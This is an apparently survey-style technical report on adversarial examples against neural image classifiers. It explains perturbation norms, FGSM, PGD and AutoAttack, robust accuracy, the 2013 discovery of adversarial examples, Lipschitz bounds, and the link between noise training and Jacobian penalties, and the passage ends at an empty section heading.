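# Adversarial sensitivity of neural classifiers and the limits of isotropic smoothness regularizers

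## Classifiers, input perturbations and ways to measure smoothness

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Today's classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person sees no relevant change.

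*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains what has become the standard example of an adversarial input. It shows a photograph of a panda, a panel of coloured noise, and the sum of the two, which still looks like the same photograph. GoogLeNet, a leading network of that year, labels the sum a gibbon, according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The noise changes each pixel value by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

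Very small adversarial changes can make a classifier mislabel most of its test pictures. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, the network labels 91.67% of unseen test pictures correctly. Accuracy drops to 39.15% when an attacker may shift every pixel value by one 8-bit step (1/255 of the range), and to 6.46% with two steps. On larger photographs of birds, a single step reduces the accuracy of the related network ResNet-50 from 73.72% to 0.15%.

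An obvious remedy is to make the classifier smoother, so that a small change in the image can cause only a small change in the output. Two ways to do this are to train on images with random noise added and to penalise the slope of the output during training. Both have helped less than expected. Two separate faults can explain a disappointing result, and telling them apart requires some vocabulary. A method may average over all the directions in which an image can change, even though a single direction causes the large change in output. Or it may measure closeness pixel by pixel, although people judge closeness differently.

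### From pixels to probabilities

A picture x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel at each point. In this report, "pixel" means one of these numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixels. ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs, has a thousand classes, and each picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixels at the usual size.

The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The loss measures how wrong the answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class.

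Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels instead. The result is the input gradient, a list of d slopes, one for each pixel. The Jacobian contains more: it is the matrix of derivatives of all the network's outputs with respect to all the pixels, with one row for each class and one column for each pixel. (Some authors take the scores as the outputs, others the probabilities.)

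A classifier with two input pixels and two classes illustrates these quantities. The score for "cat" is 3x₁ and the score for "dog" is 4x₂, so the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). For the picture (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 1.8 and 1.6, which gives a margin of 0.2 in favour of "cat" and a probability of 0.55 for "cat". If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.598 and the input gradient is (−1.35, 1.80), so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss.

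Now each pixel changes by 0.05. If both get brighter, the margin shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15 and the answer is still "cat". If the first gets darker and the second brighter, the scores become 1.65 and 1.80, and the answer is "dog". The two cases differ only in the sign of the first pixel's change.

### Norms, balls and what people can see

We write δ for the change to the picture. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The change that turned "cat" into "dog" has L-infinity norm 0.05 and L2 norm 0.071. A pixel-space ball is the set of all pictures within a fixed distance ε of a given picture, measured in one of these norms.

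The norm used to limit a perturbation determines which norm of the gradient measures the classifier's sensitivity to it. For a small step, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's slope times that pixel's change. Under an L2 limit of ε, the attacker does best by moving along the gradient, which raises the loss by ε times the gradient's L2 norm. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, which raises the loss by ε times the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes. In each case, the gradient is measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) state this rule for all such pairs of norms in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They also point out that the pixels' contributions add up in a chosen perturbation instead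 of cancelling as they do in random noise.

In the two-pixel case the L1 norm of the gradient is 3.15, so the rule predicts a loss increase of 0.158 for ε = 0.05. The true increase is 0.173. The difference comes from the curvature of the loss, which a linear estimate leaves out.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, uses three radii that have become conventional: an L-infinity radius of 8/255 or an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity radius of 4/255 for ImageNet. They are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same everywhere in the ball. The two CIFAR-10 balls differ considerably in shape. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 pixel values by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, far outside the L2 ball. The L2 ball lets a single pixel value change by half its range if the others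 stay fixed.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a test of how large these changes look to people. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then another picture, and had to say whether the two pictures were the same. The table shows their answers alongside the ResNet-18 figures.

| L-infinity radius | Accuracy of ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under attack | Photograph pairs that people called "different" |
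| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91.67% | 4.1% |
| 1/255 | 39.15% | not tested |
| 2/255 | 6.46% | 7% |
| 4/255 | 0.04% | 11% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 39% |

The comparison is rough because the columns use different images and the perturbations in the right-hand column targeted networks hardened against attack. Still, at 2/255 the classifier fails almost completely, while people hardly notice anything.

People spot perturbations better when they know what to look for. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 participants saw examples of clean and perturbed bird photographs and then judged fifty pictures each. Most spotted the perturbation at 4/255, and at 8/255 the success rate passed 80%. In a smaller test on face photographs, in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), people did no better than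 guessing at 4/255, but were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% of the time at 16/255.

Perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255 can therefore fairly be called invisible, but the word is less accurate at 8/255, where the subject of the picture is still recognisable. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that a suitable L-infinity limit leaves the evidence for the original class mostly intact even where people can detect the change. They also found that perturbations between 2/255 and 16/255 influence people's judgements. When asked which of two perturbed copies looked more like a cat, for example, participants leaned slightly towards the one that networks also scored as more cat-like.

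### Attacks and adversarial training

An attack is a search for a point in the ball where the loss is high enough to change the answer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(input gradient)

This step changed the prediction from "cat" to "dog" in the example above. For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the exact worst point in the L-infinity ball. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves away from x, so the signs computed at x may be wrong a short distance away.

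Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. It starts from a random point in the ball. At each step, it moves every pixel by α along the sign of the current gradient, then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit and keeps all values between 0 and 1. For an L2 ball, the step follows the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. Settings vary; for example, in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used twenty steps of size ε/4 from each of three random starts per image and counted the worst outcome.

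Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Writing θ for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, training should solve

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. At each step of this procedure, called adversarial training, PGD perturbs a copy of every picture in the current batch, and the optimizer then updates the weights to lower the loss on those copies. If the inner loss were small for every permitted δ, no attack within the ball could succeed, but PGD only estimates the maximum, so the guarantee depends on how close that estimate is. The formula also doesn't specify which ball to use. Mądry and colleagues chose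 the L-infinity ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and named fuller notions of similarity as a direction for later work.

Adversarial training is still the field's main method, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model classifies 99.50% of clean images correctly. The most robust model at a perturbation size of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack.

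### Robust accuracy and why the measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly for every perturbation in a stated ball. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead report the share of images on which a particular attack failed.

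That figure can be too high but not too low. A successful attack produces a misclassified picture, which proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but an attack can also fail because the search missed one. Certification methods instead prove, for some pictures, that no perturbation within a given distance, called the certified radius, can change the classifier's answer. They give a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

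The measured value can be far from the true value, as the two-pixel classifier shows. Multiplying both of its scores by 1,000 changes no picture's label, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the margin on the picture (0.6, 0.4) is now 200, and the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the 32-bit arithmetic of most neural networks rounds to zero. The input gradient also rounds to zero, so FGSM leaves the picture unchanged and correctly labelled. This is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients uninformative, so attacks fail although nearby errors remain. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) documented the same failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all the entries of the defence's gradient were zero, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough for PGD to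 find far more errors.

Their answer was AutoAttack, now the standard measuring instrument. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far;
- the same search on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot disturb;
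- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the classifier's output.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than fifty published models, and for thirteen of them robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had reported. They offered it as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack.

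In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled alternatives to AutoAttack under a fixed limit on queries to the network. For L2-bounded perturbations, the set of attacks that used the fewest queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences. They argue that high robust accuracy under AutoAttack may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the procedure cannot distinguish the two. They also object to reporting robust accuracy at a single radius ε, because accuracy falls as ε grows and the curves of two models can cross. When they moved ε away from the conventional L2 value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

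Even a correct AutoAttack figure would measure robustness only within one ball, defined by a single norm and radius. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

### Three senses of "isotropic"

Isotropic means the same in all directions. The word can mean three things when applied to a smoothness requirement, and researchers do not always specify which.

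One way to measure smoothness is to average the loss over random directions. This means adding Gaussian noise, an independent random number drawn from a bell curve for each pixel, and requiring the loss to stay low on average. Noise training does this, as does randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of a picture at prediction time. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, and it seldom lines up with the harmful one. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that its expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero, so in many cases it hardly makes the picture harder to classify.

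Another way to measure smoothness is to sum the squared slopes over all directions. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, found by squaring every entry and adding the results. It is isotropic because it does not depend on the axes along which one measures the slopes. Jacobian penalties use this measure, as do the contractive penalties that researchers first devised for auto-encoders (networks trained to compress and reconstruct their input). Such a penalty can be the same whether sensitivity is spread out or concentrated. For example, a two-pixel classifier whose Jacobian has rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) incurs a penalty of 50, and so does one with rows (7, 0) and (0, 1), although the steepest slope is 5 in the first case and 7 in the second.

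Averaging the squared change in the outputs over small random perturbations gives the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, up to a scale factor. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in each pixel, the factor is s². For a random step of unit length, it is 1/d, where d is the input dimension (3,072 for CIFAR-10), so the average is much smaller than the squared change in the worst direction. The Frobenius norm itself is never smaller than the steepest slope, and with ten classes it is at most √10 (about 3.2) times that slope. Driving the norm to zero would therefore flatten the worst direction too, but how much useful slope a network has to give up on the way is an open question.

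The remaining sense concerns the ball of allowed perturbations. Worst-direction smoothing discourages output change in the direction where the output changes most, rather than averaging over directions. It includes FGSM training, PGD training and penalties on the largest slope of the Jacobian. It also includes penalties on the input gradient, because the loss is a single number and its steepest slope is the L2 norm of its gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small ε, training on an even mix of clean and attacked images amounts to penalising the gradient's dual norm. With an L2 attack, this reproduces double backpropagation, a penalty from 1991. With FGSM, it gives a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm.

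The search for the worst-case perturbation is confined to a ball that treats all pixels alike. The L2 ball is round. The L-infinity ball is a cube, whose corners lie farther from the centre than its faces, but every pixel can still change by up to the same amount, whether it sits in a patch of empty sky or on the outline of a person's face. Certified radii also treat all pixels alike, because they are distances in pixel space. A defence can therefore find the most damaging direction at every training step and still use an isotropic definition of a small change, unless it replaces the pixel norm with a perceptual distance, which is built or trained to agree with human judgements of similarity.

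## The 2013 discovery of adversarial examples

In 2013 a group of researchers, most of them at Google and New York University, were studying what image classifiers had learned. One of their methods was to look for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a different answer. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, the group expected to see changes to the background or to the structure of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. The group named the altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013).

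The finding contradicted most researchers' assumption that around every training picture there is some small radius within which the network gives the correct class a high probability. Discussion at the time centred on the harder question of whether networks also recognise pictures that are far away in pixel space, such as the same object from another angle. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that these arguments relied on the unstated assumption that networks classify nearby pictures correctly.

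### Searching for the nearest misclassified picture

The search starts from a picture x and a chosen wrong label l. The goal is the shortest perturbation r, in the L2 norm, for which the network assigns label l to x + r while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a substitute:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, and the second rewards the wrong label. For a given c, the researchers ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates curvature from past gradients and here keeps each pixel within its valid range. They then varied c to change the label with as little distortion as possible, whereas FGSM and PGD fix the radius in advance. All three methods can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the true minimum distance may be shorter than the one L-BFGS finds.

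They applied this to three kinds of network. The smallest were classifiers for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Some were linear, some had two hidden layers, and one was built on top of an auto-encoder. The second kind was AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The third was QuocNet, which had about a billion weights and had learned from some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. The researchers added a car classifier on top of it.

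The search succeeded on every picture tested. For 64 ImageNet photographs, the average change to AlexNet's input was 0.0065 of the pixel range, less than two 8-bit steps. In the paper's printed examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

Deliberate evasion of classifiers was already an established subject. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter. Also in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, reposted 2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradient descent against small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. They altered a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7, and disguised malicious PDF files by adding keywords. Five to ten additions got nearly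 all the files past a linear SVM. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had only a substitute classifier trained on 100 files. The neural networks seemed harder to evade, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to flat regions where the search had no gradient to follow, an early case of gradient masking. Szegedy and colleagues showed that large image networks fail too, and that the changes can be too small to see.

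### Chosen and random perturbations of equal length

Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared a chosen perturbation with random noise of the same size. They measured size per pixel, as the square root of the average squared change over the 784 pixels. Multiplying this by √784 = 28 gives the L2 length, so a size of 0.06 means a length of 1.68. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 has the same average squared change, so its length is also about 1.68. With 784 independent draws, that length varies by only 2% or 3% from one picture to the next. The two perturbations therefore move the picture about equally far, but in different directions.

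The test used three networks, A, B and C. A and B were trained on one half of the 60,000 MNIST training digits, and C was trained on the other half. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B's hidden layers had 123 and 456 units. The table shows each network's error on test digits.

| Change to the test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
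| None | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Chosen against A, size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Chosen against B, size 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Chosen against C, size 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Chosen against A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Chosen against B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
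| Chosen against C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation raised network A's error by 0.2 percentage points, while the adversarial perturbation raised it to 100%. Even when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, making it more than sixteen times as large and the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. These networks would have seemed very smooth if judged by their average response to random noise.

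The paper also contains an early test of an isotropic penalty, weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. In a linear classifier the weights are the Jacobian of the scores, so weight decay penalises the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm. With λ = 0.0001, the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training digits to zero was 0.062, and the test error was 7.4%. Raising λ to 0.01 increased the distortion to 0.1 and the error to 9.4%. With λ = 1 the distortion reached 0.14, but the test error was 20%. The strongest penalty thus multiplied the required distortion by 2.3 and the test error by 2.7 relative to the weakest. The first increase in λ raised the distortion about as much as the second and added much less test error, but the attack still succeeded on every training digit.

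Depth had little effect on how much distortion was needed to cause misclassification. Two networks with two hidden layers had test errors of about 1.6%, far lower than any linear classifier's, but distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 were enough to make them misclassify.

Szegedy and colleagues also tried a forerunner of adversarial training, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. One network trained this way had a clean test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone.

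### Transfer to other networks

The table also shows transfer, the extent to which perturbations made for one network fool another. The smallest perturbations transferred weakly. Those made for A gave C, which shared no training digits with A, an error of 5.9% on the test set, compared with 2.1% on clean digits. Enlarging them to 0.1 raised C's error to 43%, while noise of the same size gave an error of 2.7%. Perturbations also transferred between different kinds of model. Those made for the most heavily penalised linear classifier, with a size of 0.14, fooled the networks with two hidden layers on 47% to 48% of the training digits, all of which those networks had classified correctly before perturbation.

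The jump after enlargement makes sense if different networks draw similar boundaries between classes. A minimal perturbation stops just past the boundary of the network it targets, so it may fall short of another network's boundary slightly farther away. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured these distances on MNIST in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Along the adversarial direction, one network's boundary lay 1.64 from the picture on average, and the gap to another network's boundary was only 0.32. But they also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers, so vulnerability to direct attack does not guarantee transfer.

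A better predictor is the angle between two models' input gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that models with more closely aligned gradients were fooled by more similar perturbations. This similarity can be low between ordinarily trained networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD examples transfer weakly between ordinarily trained classifiers and better between adversarially trained ones, even of different designs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 architectures, also found that adversarially trained networks are the better source of transferable examples. One interpretation is that adversarial training removes many of the sensitive directions specific to one network and leaves those that adversarially trained networks share.

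### A stability bound computed layer by layer

Szegedy and colleagues also worked out a limit on how much a network can amplify any perturbation. The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖r‖

holds for every picture x and every perturbation r. Their upper bound on L, which Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, believe to be the first for a neural network, comes from treating each layer separately.

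A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Multiplying by W stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of W's largest singular value. Adding the constant leaves the difference unchanged, and replacing negative values with zero cannot increase it. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, cannot increase it either. The whole network therefore stretches the difference by at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still gives this product as the basic bound.

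For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues listed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Leaving aside the network's normalisation steps, the product is

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 790,000

This figure is only an upper bound, so AlexNet may never amplify a perturbation 790,000 times. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 10, so the bound is 100, but together the two layers return their input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is exact only when each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. A large product of singular values therefore doesn't establish whether adversarial examples exist.

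A small product of the layers' bounds, L, does guarantee some robustness. If the network's top score leads the runner-up by m, a perturbation of length ‖r‖ can reduce that lead by at most √2 · L · ‖r‖, so the answer cannot change within a distance of m / (√2 · L). L has to be small relative to m, since scaling up the scores increases both. With m = 10 and L = 790,000, the guarantee covers a distance of at most 0.000009, while the perturbations that fooled AlexNet had a length of about 2.5. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and later researchers developed this idea into networks with bounded slopes.

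*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) shows how loose the product is. For the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet, the product was about 2,510, while the steepest slope at any of 500 sampled ImageNet photographs was 1.44, some 1,700 times smaller. Comparing ordinary photographs with one another underestimated the steepest slope. Across a million random pairs, the largest ratio of the change in output to the distance between the two pictures was 0.0073, about 200 times smaller than 1.44.

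Part of the excess comes from misaligned layers. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if each layer has one dominant direction, unrelated to those of the other layers, the bound is too large by a factor of about π for each activation step, or nearly 100 for five layers. They also proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers.

### Rare pockets or many small aligned changes

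Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for the failures. They guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability, which random sampling almost never hits. They also guessed that these pockets are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so virtually every test picture has one nearby.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) spelled out the analogy with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and is right on every irrational number but wrong on every rational one. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, yet every test case has misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. They asked why training would produce such a strange rule.

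Goodfellow and colleagues, a group that included Szegedy, proposed a simpler cause in 2014. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. Its slopes are its weights, so an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can move the score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, which equals

ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Take ε = 1/255 and m = 0.01. With MNIST's 784 pixels the score moves by 0.03, but with the 150,528 pixels of an ImageNet picture it moves by 5.9, although no pixel has changed by more than one 8-bit step. If each pixel's change has a random sign and the weights are equal in size, the score typically moves by only about 0.015, smaller by a factor equal to the square root of n.

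Modern nonlinear networks have many linear parts, because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes the networks vulnerable to the same attack, and they tested the idea with FGSM. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error of a linear classifier distinguishing 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. These are strong results for a single step, but the perturbations have an L2 length of up to 7, about four times that of the perturbations Szegedy and colleagues found by search.

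The argument could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point, any perturbation roughly aligned with the gradient will work. Networks trained on the same task may also learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, which would be hard to explain if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets.

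Later measurements were evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added Gaussian noise to adversarial images and checked whether the label changed. Moving all the images out of the adversarial region took considerably stronger noise than the original adversarial distortion, although the regions around clean images were even more stable. Tramèr and colleagues searched for orthogonal perturbations that all fooled the same MNIST network. They found 44 per digit on average, about 25 of which also fooled a second network. Random combinations of these perturbations, with a length of 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15 directions, about two of which transferred.

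So the adversarial regions are broad, but 25 directions out of 784 are few, and a random perturbation lies mostly outside them. Random sampling would therefore miss the regions, as originally guessed. There also seem to be very many regions. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that make a classifier assign more than a hundred different ImageNet pictures to a hundred freely chosen classes at once. A rough calculation from this result gives roughly 10¹⁰⁰ distinct high-confidence regions around each picture.

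Tanay and Griffin objected to the linear explanation, arguing that the original score is also a sum over n pixels, so it grows with n just as the attacker's change to it does. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added some noise, and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to 0.16 per pixel, so having fifty times as many pixels gave the attacker no advantage. Enlarging an image mostly repeats information, so the experiment tests only the effect of pixel count, not that of richer images.

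Tanay and Griffin also objected that a linear classifier need not have adversarial examples. They trained one on pictures whose left half was noise and whose right half was either black or white. The noise did not affect the classifier's output, so the only way to change its answer was to repaint the right half, which a person would notice. They proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts so that it runs close to the data, and that stronger regularisation reduces the tilt.

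Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. Networks built from the layers described above are piecewise linear, so a straight path through pixel space crosses a finite number of pieces, each with a constant gradient. They computed every piece on the path from a picture to its FGSM example. The path crossed many pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction, and the gradient along it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. The gradient would hardly have changed if the network behaved linearly over that distance.

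The arithmetic of aligned changes still holds despite this result, because it applies to the gradient at any one point, and FGSM only requires that enough of the signs stay correct along the path. The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear is harder to defend. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, which makes them more linear than ordinary networks. They left open whether the added linearity causes the resistance or only accompanies it.

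## Noise training and Jacobian penalties on handwritten digits

Long before the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers added random noise to the inputs during training because it sometimes helped a network do better on unseen data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that small noise affects the loss in the same way as a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. (Tikhonov regularisers are penalties on squared derivatives.) Noise training and Jacobian penalties are therefore nearly the same method, so results for one are relevant to the other.

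### What small noise adds to the loss

Take a network with a single output f(x) and a target value t, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(f(x) − t)². Add noise δ to the picture, drawn independently for each pixel with mean 0 and variance s². For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives the new output:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + a + b, where a = Σᵢ δᵢ fᵢ and b = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ δⱼ fᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to pixel i, and fᵢⱼ is its second derivative with respect to pixels i and j. So a comes from the slope of the function and b from its curvature. Writing e for the error f(x) − t on the clean picture, the loss on the noisy picture is

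½(e + a + b)² ≈ ½e² + e·a + ½a² + e·b

The terms left out contain the noise to the third power or higher. The next step is to average over the noise. Each δᵢ averages to zero, so e·a disappears. The product δᵢδⱼ averages to s² if i and j are the same pixel and to zero if they are not, which leaves two second-order terms:

- ½a² averages to ½ s² Σᵢ fᵢ²
- e·b averages to ½ s² e Σᵢ fᵢᵢ

(Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ in the curvature term, which makes no difference to the result.)

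The slope term is never negative, so it works as a penalty. The curvature term can have either sign, and a network trained on it directly might lower its loss without limit. Bishop's main contribution was to show that the curvature term is negligible at order s² near the optimum. Squared error is lowest when the output for a picture equals the average of that picture's targets. A small penalty shifts the best output away from that average by an amount proportional to s². The error e, averaged over the targets, is then also proportional to s², which makes the curvature term proportional to s⁴.

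The individual errors don't have to be small for this to work. If half of all readers would call a scrawled digit a 4 and the other half a 9, the best output for "4" is ½. It is wrong by ½ for every reader, but the errors average to zero.

A network with several outputs has one such slope term for each, and their sum is the squared Frobenius norm:

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + ½ s² ‖J‖²

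For the two-pixel classifier with scores 3x₁ and 4x₂, the squared norm of the Jacobian is 9 + 16 = 25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds ½ × 0.01 × 25 = 0.125 to a squared-error loss on the scores. The formula is exact here for noise of any size because the scores are linear.

Bishop also analysed a form of cross-entropy in which each output is a separate probability p. The curvature term drops out again, but the formula now divides each squared slope by p(1 − p). In terms of the scores, noise training therefore penalises each score's squared slope in proportion to p(1 − p). This weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so noise training penalises slopes only lightly on pictures the network already classifies with confidence. A penalty on the Jacobian of the scores does not have this weighting.

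Isotropic methods do well on tasks suited to squared error, such as image denoising. In the denoising experiments of *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023), networks trained with noise or a Jacobian penalty had about the same worst-case error as adversarially trained ones. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) applies Bishop's result in reverse, penalising gradients to get a classifier that behaves as if trained with noise.

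### Where the expansion fails

The derivation needs a network flexible enough to reach the average target, plenty of data, and noise small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible. Grandvalet et al. (1997) show in *Noise Injection* that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on the network's overall smoothness. The formula is therefore least reliable for networks with abrupt changes in output, which most need smoothing.

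Suppose an output is constant around a training picture but jumps from the correct value of 0 to 1 once a certain pixel brightens by 0.2. Every derivative at the picture is zero, so the Jacobian penalty is zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 crosses the jump in about 2.3% of draws, and each crossing adds 0.5 to the loss. Training with noise would therefore discourage the jump, even though the supposedly equivalent Jacobian penalty has no effect on it.

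One response is to penalise the Jacobian at points beyond the training data as well. Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, did this at unlabelled points they generated in the space around the data. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), this moved the boundaries between classes further from the data than penalising the Jacobian only at the training images.

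### A contractive penalty, one layer at a time

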